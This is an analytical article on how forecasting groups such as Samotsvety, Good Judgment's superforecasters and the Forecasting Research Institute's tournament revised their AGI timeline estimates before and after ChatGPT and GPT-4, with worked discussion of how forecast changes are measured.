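# How elite forecasting teams revised their AGI dates after ChatGPT, GPT-4 and reasoning models

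## The forecasters, the releases and how a change of forecast is measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Researchers have not agreed on one test for it, so each study of when AGI will arrive uses its own. Forecasts have come from heads of AI companies, academic researchers, users of forecasting websites, and people with no particular background in AI but an unusually good record of predicting elections, wars and prices. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compares five such sets of forecasts and concludes that every group shortened its estimates in recent years.

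Between 2022 and 2025, several groups with strong forecasting records published AGI dates, and some did so more than once. Over the same years OpenAI released ChatGPT, GPT-4 and its first reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. A change from one published date to the next is sometimes due to what was released in between, but dates also move for reasons that have nothing to do with AI.

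### Who counts as an elite forecaster

The word "superforecaster" comes from four geopolitical forecasting tournaments that IARPA, the research wing of the US intelligence community, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. University teams competed to get the best predictions out of a crowd, and the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won every year. Its thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts on more than 500 events, according to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019).

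IARPA judged accuracy by the Brier score, which is the squared gap between probability and outcome, summed over the possible answers. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). In an example from GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, someone who gives 70% to an event that then happens scores (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.18. If the event doesn't happen, the same forecast scores 0.98.

At the end of each year the project took the top 2% of its forecasters, named them superforecasters and put them in teams together. If they had ranked that high by luck, their accuracy should have fallen back towards the average the following year. It didn't, and Mellers and colleagues take this as evidence of skill. They also report that the strongest behavioural predictor of accuracy was how often a person updated their forecasts. This gives some reason to expect superforecasters to revise their forecasts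 when the facts change.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "superforecaster" for both the tournament's top 2% and people whom the company Good Judgment Inc. later recruited from its public website, GJ Open, for their high accuracy.

A good Brier score is evidence of good forecasting habits, but much weaker evidence that a particular AGI date in the 2040s is right. The tournament questions concerned events months to a year away, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, and nobody has a scored record on twenty-year AGI questions. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) notes that questions about the fate of humanity give "slow accuracy feedback". Questions about AGI dates have the same problem. 80,000 Hours also points out that skill at forecasting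 near-term current events may not carry over to radically novel ones.

An elite forecasting team can include people who aren't superforecasters. Samotsvety is a small team started primarily by Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland, according to EA Forum's *Samotsvety Forecasting*. It came first in the 2020 and 2021 seasons of CSET-Foretell, a forecasting competition later renamed INFER. Its relative Brier score in 2021 was −3.259, against −0.889 for the runner-up, according to Samotsvety's *Team achievements*. Negative scores are better than the crowd's. Eight of the sixteen members listed on that page hold the superforecaster title, but none of the three founders does.

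The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose chief scientist is Tetlock, recruits panels of superforecasters and subject experts and publishes their forecasts, so "FRI's forecast" always means the forecast of a particular panel. The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, and it builds explicit models of AI progress. It fits the label "elite forecasting team" least well because it is primarily a research group, though Lifland, one of its research leads, ranks second on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard.

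Lifland's name appears twice there, and another Samotsvety member, Molly Hickman, was working as a data analyst at FRI. The groups read each other's work and have some people in common, so when two of them move their forecasts in the same direction, that is weaker evidence than two independent changes would be.

### The releases

Five OpenAI releases serve as the markers against which later revisions can be set.

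- ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, the date in HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025). What was new was mostly access: anyone could hold a conversation with the model, free of charge.
- GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023 and accepted images as well as text. OpenAI put it around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had been around the bottom 10%, as insideHPC's *OpenAI Annouces GPT-4, Scores in Top 10% on Bar Exam* (2023) reported. The claim got enormous publicity and later a critical second look, in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4’s Bar Exam Performance*.
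- o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, was the first of OpenAI's reasoning models. In its announcement OpenAI (2024) gave a score of 83% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, against 13% for the older GPT-4o. The 83% belonged to the next version, which was still in development.
- OpenAI first presented o3 in December 2024, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's new o3 and o4-mini models reason with images and tools* notes, and OpenAI (2025) released it on 16 April 2025. It could search the web and run Python code in the middle of its reasoning.
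- GPT-5 arrived in August 2025. It joined a fast model and a slower reasoning model in one system that chose between them for each request.

A release date is a rough guide to when a forecaster learned something. ChatGPT ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022, according to OpenAI (2022), and people who followed the field closely had used related models for months. They may have learned more from ChatGPT about public demand than about capability. Forecasters saw OpenAI's claims about o3 four months before they could try the full model. The cleanest boundary in the record happens to come from a large tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives 31 October 2022 as the day the forecasts froze, thirty days before ChatGPT's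 release.

### Median years and probabilities

Forecasters give either a median year, by which they think there is a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived, or a probability that it will arrive by a set date, such as 15% by 2030. Both are points on the same curve of probability against year, which starts near zero today and rises over time. One point doesn't determine the others, so converting between the two forms requires an assumption about the curve's shape.

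The simplest assumption is that AGI, if it has not yet arrived, is equally likely to arrive in each coming year. If the median lies m years away, the probability within t years is then

P = 1 − 2^(−t/m).

A median 30 years off gives about 21% within ten years. Run backwards, 10% within ten years implies a median about 66 years off.

The formula can be checked against a table from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Epoch reviewed published timelines and listed medians beside probabilities, filling gaps with a fitted curve. For a 2022 survey of AI researchers, the table has a median of 2059 and chances of 12% by 2030, 40% by 2050 and 74% by 2100. Counting from 2022, the formula gives 14%, 41% and 77%, which is close. The formula does badly on the "biological anchors" model of Ajeya Cotra, who estimated when developers could afford as much computation as nature used to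 produce intelligence. That model has a median of 2052 but only an 8% chance by 2030. The formula's 17% is too high because Cotra's curve starts slowly and then steepens.

More elaborate curves can go wrong too. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, had put "more than a 10% chance" on transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Epoch AI fitted a curve to the 2060 and 2100 figures and got 24% by 2030, well above what his 2036 figure suggests. Epoch warned readers that the fit would miss important parts of his view. A converted number is precise enough to distinguish 5% from 25%, but not to show that someone's forecast changed by three percentage points.

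Medians, too, can miss a change of forecast. Someone who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2100 has no median date this century, and would still have none after doubling that chance to 40%. Some surveys avoid this problem by using a conditional median, the median year assuming that AGI arrives before some cut-off. This date is earlier than the ordinary median. For a forecaster who gives AGI an 80% chance by 2100, the conditional median is the year by which the ordinary probability reaches 40%, half of 80%.

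### Three ways to measure one revision

The same change of forecast can be measured in years, in percentage points or as a ratio of odds. Suppose a forecaster, Ann, moves her median date for AGI from 2045 to 2040 and her probability of AGI by 2030 from 10% to 20%. Her median has moved five years earlier, and her probability has risen by ten percentage points. Her odds of AGI by 2030, the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, have gone from 1/9 to 1/4, a ratio of 2.25.

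| Forecaster | Median year | Probability by 2030 | Shift in years | Shift in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2045 → 2040 | 10% → 20% | 5 | 10 | 2.25 |
| Ben | 2070 → 2050 | 4% → 6% | 20 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Cara | 2060 → 2058 | 1% → 5% | 2 | 4 | 5.2 |

Ben's revision was the largest when measured in years, Ann's when measured in percentage points and Cara's when measured in odds. The results differ because the measures cover different parts of the probability curve. A shift in the median describes the middle of the curve, and a sceptic with a distant median can bring it forward by decades, while an optimist with a median of 2032 has almost no room to do so. A change in percentage points describes one early stretch of the curve and is smaller near 0% and 100%, where the probability has little room left to move.

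The change in odds is arguably the fairest measure of how strongly someone took the evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by how much likelier the evidence is if AGI is coming by 2030 than if it isn't. Suppose two people agree that a new model is three times likelier if AGI is coming by 2030. The one who started at 25% goes to 50%, and the one who started at 1% goes to about 3%. The first forecast rises by 25 percentage points and the second by about 2, even though both people gave the evidence the same weight and tripled their odds.

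The drawback of using odds is that they magnify changes in small probabilities, where answers are least careful. Going from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, but may only reflect different rounding. Mellers and colleagues found evidence that superforecasters can reliably distinguish at least 12 levels of probability, but that falls far short of showing that 1% and 2% are different beliefs.

A forecaster who said 2050 at the start of 2023 and has learned nothing since should still say 2050 at the start of 2025, with 25 years to go instead of 27. One who still says "27 years away" has moved the date from 2050 to 2052. Charts of years remaining therefore slope downwards even when nobody has changed their mind. 80,000 Hours shows the estimate on Metaculus, a forecasting website, falling from 50 years to five within four years, and the passage of time explains only four years of that 45-year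 drop.

A year without AGI is weak evidence about when it will arrive. Suppose our forecaster had given a 2% chance to AGI arriving in 2023 or 2024. Once those years pass without it, the chance of AGI by 2050 falls from 50% to 49%, and the median moves later by some months. The shift is larger for people who expected AGI soon. Under the conversion formula above, the median moves a full year later for every year that passes, so the formula suits a single date and should not be used to follow someone's forecasts over time. In either case, years without AGI push the median later, so a median that moves earlier needs some other explanation.

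### What else can change the number

The definition of AGI may have changed between forecasts. A question about passing a conversation test and a question about replacing workers can both be labeled "AGI" and have answers decades apart. Smaller details in a question also affect the date. The Metaculus question requires robotic abilities, so a forecaster who thinks robots lag behind software should give it a later date than a question about office work.

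A panel's median can also move because its members changed. If five panellists have medians of 2035, 2040, 2050, 2070 and 2090, the panel's median is 2050. If the 2090 forecaster drops out and someone who says 2038 joins, the panel's median becomes 2040, even though nobody has revised a forecast. Murphy and colleagues found that differences between experts account for 51% of the variation in their panel's forecasts, with each expert's own uncertainty making up the rest, so this kind of turnover can easily affect the median. Comparing only matched respondents, people who answered the same question both times, avoids the problem, but few studies of AGI dates have them.

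The method used to combine forecasts also has a large effect. If two people give probabilities of 1% and 50%, the average is 25.5%, but the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of about 9%. The Good Judgment Project averaged the logarithms of the odds, then adjusted the result up or down according to how past questions had turned out. Epoch AI found that combined timelines were more sensitive to the choice of method than to the weight given to each forecast, especially when the forecasts came from models that disagreed widely.

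Discussion also changes people's forecasts, so a forecast published after months of argument may differ from a first guess even if no new AI system was released in between. FRI's 2022 tournament took its forecasters through four stages over four months and rewarded them for rationales that improved other people's forecasts. In randomised comparisons, the Good Judgment Project's teams beat individuals working alone four years in a row, so discussion usually improves accuracy.

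Finally, forecasters can change their model of the problem. Cotra's biological anchors model gives a 47% chance by 2050. Tom Davidson's "outside view" model, which is based on how long researchers have tried without success rather than on how AI works, gives 11%. A forecaster who trusts the two equally would forecast 29%. If the forecaster changes the weighting to 80:20 in Cotra's favour, the forecast rises to about 40%, even though neither model has changed.

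A release can itself cause a forecaster to change models. For example, someone may have watched GPT-4 at work, decided that extrapolating from computing power is a better method than counting the years of failed attempts at AGI, and changed their date as a result. Comparing two medians can't show whether the forecaster changed models because of GPT-4 or because of a persuasive essay, but the written reasons that forecasters publish with their numbers sometimes can.

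## One small team asked twice: Samotsvety in September 2022 and January 2023

In September 2022 and again in January 2023, Samotsvety published forecasts of when AGI would arrive. Mostly the same people took part in both rounds. ChatGPT came out 52 days before the group met for the second round, and GPT-4 came out 52 days after that meeting. The group changed its definition of AGI between the rounds, so comparing the two forecasts does not isolate ChatGPT's effect.

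### The group and its record

Samotsvety won the CSET-Foretell forecasting contest in 2020 and 2021. In 2020 its three founders had a relative score of −0.912, against −0.062 for the runner-up (lower is better), and finished fifth, sixth and seventh as individuals. In 2021 even the contest's own "Pro Forecasters" finished far behind them, at −0.267. The founders then invited other people with strong records, mostly from GJ Open. Twelve members list their GJ Open Brier scores on Samotsvety's track-record page, and each is 18% to 37% lower (better) than the median listed beside it.

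Most of this record comes from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolved within twelve months, as the group pointed out when it published its AGI dates. But its members knew more about AI than a typical panel of generalists. According to Samotsvety, most of the September forecasters had read or skimmed a long report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and the group had discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. About five had some expertise in AI. Eli Lifland, who ran the September survey, said he would trust the group's forecast over one from superforecasters, though he admitted he was biased.

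80,000 Hours treats the same interest in AI as a weakness, because people who spend their spare time on AI risk may already expect AGI soon. Samotsvety itself acknowledged that recruiting some members through social connections had tilted it towards effective altruism, a movement in which many people see AI as a leading threat to humanity. The members who cared most about AI may also have been the most likely to volunteer for the AGI questions.

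### The two forecasts

The FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, requested the September forecast and defined AGI, roughly, as AI systems that transform the world as profoundly as cheap AI able to replace all human labour would. Eleven forecasters answered. For each question, Lifland removed the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of the odds from the other nine.

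The result was a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years (by late 2042) and a 73% chance by 2100. Individual answers ran from 10% to 70% for the first date and from 45% to 80% for the second. Lifland published no reasons with the numbers because the forecasters hadn't had time to write them.

He did test for the tilt towards effective altruism by calculating a separate result for the five forecasters who hadn't been highly engaged in the movement before they joined. They gave 26% within 20 years and 77% by 2100, so they were slightly more sceptical about the near term and slightly less sceptical about the long term. Each figure is based on three people's answers, though, because he removed the highest and lowest.

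The group held a second round because Epoch AI wanted a fresh estimate for its review of AGI timelines. The forecasters met on 21 January 2023, and Yagudin, Mann and Sempere (2023) published the answers three days later in *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*. AGI now meant a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test, a conversation test in which judges try hard to expose the AI and the human participants try hard to prove they are human. The human participants had to be in the top 5% of the population for general knowledge and could consult experts. To pass, the AI had to convince at least half of the judges that it was more human than at least a third of the human participants.

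Eight people submitted forecasts, which the group published without names.

| Forecaster | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2050 | AGI by 2100 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39% | 75% | 78% | 2034 |
| F3 | 28% | 70% | 87% | 2039 |
| F4 | 26% | 58% | 93% | 2039 |
| F5 | 35% | 73% | 91% | 2037 |
| F6 | 40% | 65% | 80% | 2035 |
| F7 | 33% | 65% | 80% | 2037 |
| F8 | 20% | 50% | 70% | 2050 |
| F9 | 23% | 44% | 67% | 2060 |
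| Mean | 31% | 63% | 81% | 2041 |

Six of the eight forecasters' median years fall between 2034 and 2039. The other two, 2050 and 2060, raise the mean of all eight to 2041, compared with a median of 2038. All eight forecasters gave AGI at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2028.

Some factors in these forecasts had little to do with AI research. F1 and F6 thought the chance of AGI ever arriving was only 80% to 90%, because another catastrophe might come first. The group also said its 2030 figure depended heavily on whether China would blockade or invade Taiwan. The figure would have been roughly 20% higher if the group had assumed neither would happen.

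Epoch AI gave the new forecast more weight than any of the other four judgement-based forecasts in its review, including Metaculus and a large survey of AI researchers.

### The size of the change

The two rounds have only one date in common, 2100. Comparing them at 2042 means interpolating the January figures. On a straight line between 31% in 2030 and 63% in 2050, the probability by 2042 is

31% + (12/20) × 32% ≈ 50%.

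Other methods give similar answers. If AGI has the same chance of arriving in each year between 2030 and 2050, given that it hasn't arrived already, the probability by 2042 is 53%. Epoch AI fitted a curve to each person's forecast, combined the curves and got a median of 2043, which puts the probability by 2042 just under 50%.

| | September 2022 | January 2023 | Shift in points | Ratio of odds |
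|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2042 | 32% | about 50% | 18 | 2.1 |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 81% | 8 | 1.6 |

The near-term shift was larger on both measures. The group gave no median year in September, but if the yearly chance of AGI was constant between 2042 and 2100, its two figures imply a median of about 2062. January's mean was 2041, about two decades earlier, after only four and a half months. In January the group gave AGI a 31% chance of arriving within seven years, almost the same as the 32% it had given for 20 years in September.

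Interpolating each of the eight January forecasts in the same way gives probabilities of AGI by 2042 from 36% to 61%. Even the lowest is above the group's September figure, so the change wasn't due to just a couple of high forecasts.

Samotsvety described the change as smaller than other organizations did. Yagudin and colleagues wrote that the September figures were "a bit lower than our current forecasts", while Epoch AI called the new timelines "significantly shorter" and 80,000 Hours called them "considerably earlier". The team's wording fits the change for 2100 but understates the one for 2042, perhaps because they had no January figure for 2042 to compare with the old 32%.

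The average of the forecasters' direct answers is a better guide to their probability of AGI by 2100 than the 89% in Epoch AI's version of the January forecast. Using 89% would make the ratio of odds for that date about 3 and the long-term shift the larger of the two, but that figure is higher than six of the eight forecasters' own answers. It is an artefact of the fitted curves, which all rise towards 100% eventually, although F1 and F6 had said their probability would never exceed 90%.

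### Changes in the averaging and the panel

Between the rounds, the group changed how it combined answers, who answered and what it asked. The change in how it combined answers barely affects the results. September's rule was to drop the highest and lowest answers and take the geometric mean of the odds for the rest. Applied to the January forecasts, it gives 30% by 2030, 64% by 2050 and 82% by 2100. A straight line between the 2030 and 2050 figures still reaches 50% at 2042.

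The overlap between the two panels makes the comparison harder to dismiss. Yagudin and colleagues described the two sets of participants as "very similar", and the published names support this. Eight of the eleven September forecasters are among the ten people thanked in January for joining the discussion or submitting forecasts. Juan Cambeiro, Molly Hickman and Alex Lyzhov are missing from the January list. Only Aaron Ho and Vidur Kapur are new, so at least six of the eight January forecasts came from people who had also forecast in September.

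Even so, losing three of eleven members can change a group's forecast considerably. Suppose all three had said 10% in September, the lowest answer anyone gave for the 20-year question. The other eight would then have been at about 45% already, and most of the rise to 50% would be due to turnover. This assumption is extreme, and nothing suggests it's true. But the group never published the individual answers from September, so outsiders can't rule out a milder version.

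Changes in the team's membership can't fully explain the higher probabilities for 2100. The highest answer in September was 80%, while three people in January gave 87%, 91% and 93%. Only two of the January participants were new, so at least one returning forecaster must have raised their answer by at least seven points.

### The change of definition

That forecaster may have been responding to the new question. An AI could meet either definition without meeting the other. It might pass the Turing test years before it transforms the economy, because it's too expensive or because regulators hold it back. It might also do most of the world's work while expert judges can still tell it from a person by some harmless quirk. A commenter on the January post raised both possibilities and asked for forecasts on economic growth or energy use instead. Misha Yagudin, one of the founders, replied that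 the group had told forecasters to read the definition "in spirit", so that such edge cases wouldn't determine the forecasts. The commenter accepted this but doubted that there was a single concept of AGI that everyone had in mind.

Reading the test in spirit probably brought the two definitions closer together. Samotsvety never asked the same people to forecast both, so the remaining gap is unknown. September's forecast gave a 32% probability by late 2042, while January's interpolated probability reaches 32% in about 2031. The new definition would explain the whole near-term shift if forecasters expected economic transformation to come about twelve years after an AI could pass the test. That's a long delay, though someone who expects companies to adopt AI slowly might find it plausible.

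Even a shorter delay of five years would shrink the shift. September's 32% would then be compared with January's figure for 2037, about 42%, which reduces the shift from 18 points to 10 and the odds ratio from 2.1 to about 1.5.

In September, the same eleven people also forecast transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution. They gave it an 81% chance by 2100, assuming no catastrophe came first. Their 73% for AGI didn't include that assumption. The eight-point difference between the answers to these similar questions is as large as the whole change for 2100 between September and January, so a different question could easily have produced that change even if nobody had revised their views.

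### The team's reasons

Unlike the September post, the January post included reasons. The first reason Yagudin and colleagues gave was that the group had had more time to think. Members had worked through arguments and counter-arguments, and had considered how much to distrust the arguments they heard, since people who worry about AI tend to pass on the worrying ones. This thinking could have changed the forecast even without any new AI releases.

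They also said that the group now relied less on base rates. One of these was Laplace's law, which estimates the chance of a first success from the number of failures so far. After n failed years, the chance of at least one success in the next k is

P = 1 − (n + 1)/(n + k + 1).

This gives a 23% chance of AGI by 2042 and 54% by 2100 if each year since 1956, when AI research got its name, counts as a failure. Some members still gave such estimates substantial weight, but the group as a whole had moved towards directly estimating how AI would progress each year and how likely a slowdown or a war over Taiwan was.

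Epoch AI thought this change of method was a large factor in the new dates, and it could have been. For example, if a forecaster's direct estimate was 60% by 2042 and Laplace's law gave 23%, weighting the two equally would give about 42%. Cutting the weight on Laplace's law to a quarter would raise the result to about 51%.

Cotra's biological anchors model gives 8% by 2030 and 47% by 2050, well below the group's 31% and 63%, so the group's direct view can't simply have been that model. The members must have had other reasons to expect fast progress in the 2020s, which the January post doesn't include.

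The remaining reason is the only one tied to events. Members had spent "significant time interacting with state of the art systems", had watched others build new applications on them, and had seen the news that Microsoft was in talks to invest billions more in OpenAI. The systems they tried in those weeks very likely included ChatGPT, but Yagudin and colleagues never named it or said how much of the change each reason explained.

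ChatGPT therefore plausibly contributed to the revision, but nobody can estimate how much. For new evidence to explain the entire near-term shift, the forecasters would have had to consider the events of those months about twice as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2042 as in one where it doesn't. ChatGPT seems unlikely to have been such strong evidence, because it was built on a type of model that close followers of AI already knew. It could have had a larger effect if its popularity mattered more than its abilities, since popularity attracts investment, which pays for larger models. The mention of Microsoft suggests that at least some members were thinking about money. Trying the chatbot may also have persuaded some of them to abandon base rates, but they didn't say so.

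### After January 2023

A February 2026 copy of Samotsvety's list of posts has no further AGI forecast, so the group's published record on AGI dates stops before GPT-4. When a reader asked whether the group was making one-year forecasts about AI, Yagudin said he had written down some "soft expectations" about the next generation of language models and had encouraged others to do the same. Those expectations might have allowed a partial test, but he didn't intend to share his own on the forum.

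The closest thing to a later estimate is from October 2024, when Samotsvety (2024) published seven members' forecasts of which kinds of disaster might kill more than a million people in a single year within the following decade. They gave AI about a 10% chance of doing so, with individual answers from 1% to 40%. In the comments, one unnamed member gave about a 40% chance that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would arrive within ten years. The group's January 2023 figures imply about a 37% chance of AGI by 2034, and superintelligence is a higher bar, so this person expected faster progress than the group had on average. It is impossible to tell whether they had changed their mind since January 2023. The post refers readers to the 2022 and 2023 forecasts for more on AI.

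Several of the group's forecasters went on to work for Sentinel, an organisation that watches for emerging global catastrophes and deliberately keeps to the time-scales at which human judgement forecasts best. Its newsletter for 20 April 2026, which is typical of that approach, was partly about Anthropic's latest models. In it, Sempere (2026) reported a 14% chance of a cyberattack causing more than $15 billion in damage within a year, but gave no date for AGI. No AGI date from Sentinel's forecasters is known.

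Some members later made forecasts outside the group. Lifland co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and Tolga Bilge contributed forecasts to it through the forecasting firm FutureSearch. The views of two people from a group of eight or eleven can't substitute for a third round.

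## Superforecaster panels questioned before and after ChatGPT

Samotsvety's forecasts came from about ten people, most of whom already followed AI closely. Over the same months, Good Judgment Inc. and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) put long-range AI questions to larger groups of superforecasters, including many with no expertise in AI. Superforecasters answered a few of those questions both before and after ChatGPT's release. The median forecast rose by 12.5 percentage points on the question closest to an AGI date, and by 0.25 points on one about economic growth.

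### The Good Judgment panel

Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Joe Carlsmith worked, gave Good Judgment a $231,000 contract to have superforecasters review his report on power-seeking AI and forecast when AGI would arrive. Samotsvety's members had also studied the report. The FTX Future Fund had started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding after FTX collapsed, as Carlsmith explains in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

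The report breaks its argument into six premises. Reviewers gave a probability for each one, assuming the earlier ones were true. Only the first, Timelines, is about when AI will reach some level of ability. This premise is that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or military strategy, and that also makes plans and understands what its actions will lead to. Carlsmith calls these APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems.

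In September 2022, 21 superforecasters answered individually. Good Judgment classed 10 as AI experts and 11 as non-experts. The median for Timelines was 67.5% overall, 75% among the experts and 60% among the non-experts.

Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where the reviewers could challenge each other and change their answers. Other superforecasters also added forecasts there. In May 2023, two months after GPT-4 came out, Good Judgment reopened the questions for a last round. The median of everyone's latest forecasts was 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, up from about 2 to 1. Carlsmith's figure in the report was 65%, so by then the superforecasters thought APS systems were more likely than he did.

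### What else changed between September and May

ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two medians, and some of the superforecasters may well have raised their answers because of them. But the discussion also took place and new panellists joined during that period. To separate these causes, we would need at least a median from after the discussion but before ChatGPT, and Carlsmith gives only the two medians. The May figure may also include some forecasts from before ChatGPT, since it uses each person's last answer, whether or not they changed it in the final round.

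The panel was so divided that a few people could have produced the whole rise. In September, nine of the 21 reviewers had already given Timelines 80% or more, seven had given it 35% or less, and five had given it 60% to 70%. If the two who said 67.5% and 70% had gone up to 80%, the median would have risen to 80% with no other changes. Four newcomers who all said 80% or more would have had the same effect without anyone changing their mind.

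The medians for the other premises changed as well.

| Premise | September 2022, working alone | May 2023 | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines: APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 67.5% | 80% | +12.5 |
| Incentives: there are strong reasons to build them | 85% | 90% | +5 |
| Alignment difficulty: safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 50% | 58% | +8 |
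| High-impact failures: some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 30% | 25% | −5 |
| Disempowerment: this permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 13.5% | 5% | −8.5 |
| Catastrophe: such disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% | −36.5 |

The largest change by far was a 36.5-point fall in the median for the last premise, which concerns how bad it would be for humanity to lose power permanently. Carlsmith considers this largely a question of philosophy and ethics, and ChatGPT's release is hardly evidence about it. The discussion and the new panellists therefore probably account for most of the fall. If they could lower that median so much, they could also have raised the Timelines median by 12.5 points.

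The panel's estimates rose for all three premises about how AI will develop and fell for all three about how much harm it will do. This roughly fits a panel that was impressed by GPT-4 but trusted society to cope, though the same pattern might appear if the non-experts had simply learned from the experts. If all 11 non-experts had adopted the experts' September median of 75% for Timelines, the panel's median would have risen to 75% without any outside news.

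### The panel's AGI dates

In May 2023, after GPT-4's release, the panel also forecast AGI itself, giving a 12% chance by the start of 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. The individual answers from September 2022 cover only Carlsmith's premises, so these figures don't show how much the panel's AGI forecast had changed.

The years 2043 and 2100 come from a competition that the FTX Future Fund announced in September 2022. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead et al., 2022) offered prizes for arguments that would change the fund's mind about AGI. Its definition of AGI capped the cost of AI labour at $25 an hour. Samotsvety used the same definition that September, and Good Judgment very probably did too, since its question about losing control of AGI closely follows the competition's wording.

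The panel's figures imply a yearly chance of AGI of about 0.6% until 2043 and about 1.4% after that, assuming the chance is constant within each period. On the same assumption, the median year is about 2084.

Two other forecasts from September 2022 used the same definition and nearly the same dates.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | AGI by 2042 or 2043 | AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Beckstead, for the Future Fund | September 2022 | 20% | 60% |
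| Samotsvety | September 2022 | 32% | 73% |
| Good Judgment panel | May 2023 | 12% | 60% |

Only the Good Judgment panel had seen ChatGPT and GPT-4, yet it gave the lowest chance of AGI in the next 20 years. Samotsvety's odds for that period were about 3.5 times the panel's, a bigger difference than the doubling of the odds on Timelines. The choice of forecasters therefore mattered more here than everything that changed between September and May. The Future Fund had offered $500,000 for an analysis that would lower its estimate from 20% to 10%. Good Judgment's superforecasters, from whom the fund had planned to recruit a second jury, came within two percentage points of 10%.

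The panel gave APS systems an 80% chance by 2070 but AGI only 40%. An APS system needs to excel only at some powerful tasks, while AGI, as the competition defined it, has to do every job cheaply or change the world as much as that would. Carlsmith notes that this difference makes the two answers technically compatible, but he leaves open whether it justifies such a large gap. Quoting the 80% as the chance of AGI by 2070 doubles the panel's forecast.

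### A tournament that closed before ChatGPT

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which FRI ran from June to October 2022, is a better record of what superforecasters thought before ChatGPT. Its 169 participants considered 59 questions about threats to humanity, including some about the arrival of advanced AI.

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. These numbers are probably swapped, because 88 superforecasters answered the compulsory question about extinction from AI. Either way, about half the participants were superforecasters. The experts included specialists in nuclear war and disease as well as AI.

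The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone and then joined online groups made up of either superforecasters or experts, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Next, FRI merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the combined teams debated the questions again and submitted new forecasts. Finally, participants read other teams' written summaries and could revise their forecasts once more.

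FRI used an ordinary scoring rule for questions with answers due by 2030. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so for longer-range questions it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards a forecaster for coming close to the median of other participants, excluding anyone the forecaster has worked with. If everyone else is trying to be accurate and the forecaster can't coordinate with them, the best guess at their median should also be the best guess at the truth.

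Reciprocal scoring works less well for evidence that is hard to share. A forecaster who has spent months with new language models might privately give advanced AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035 but expect everyone else to say 5%. Reciprocal scoring rewards that forecaster for answering close to 5%. It may have kept some unusual views out of the tournament's forecasts, including those based on early signs of rapid AI progress.

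Discussion brought the superforecasters closer together. The spread of their median estimates for the date of advanced AI, measured by standard deviation, fell by 38% during the tournament. Among the AI experts it rose by 35%, although only nine of them answered. On a question about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's opinion of AI, the spread fell by 42% among the superforecasters and tripled among the AI experts. The superforecasters' final answers therefore reflected months of argument, unlike the answers Good Judgment collected that September from people working alone.

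### What the tournament's forecasters expected

FRI asked when a single system would meet four conditions for "advanced AI". It had to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less.

Another question was whether Nick Bostrom, who has written widely about the risks of advanced AI, would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. If he hadn't given a clear view, a panel of experts would guess what he'd say.

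| Question | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI, median year (90% interval) | 2060 (2035–2120) | 2046 (2029–2097) | 2046 (2029–2100) |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |

These medians come from a minority of the participants, because people concentrated on different questions. Between 32 and 34 superforecasters gave dates for advanced AI, and between 27 and 32 answered the Bostrom question. Only five AI experts answered the Bostrom question, so their figure of 9% by 2030 could easily have been quite different with another five experts.

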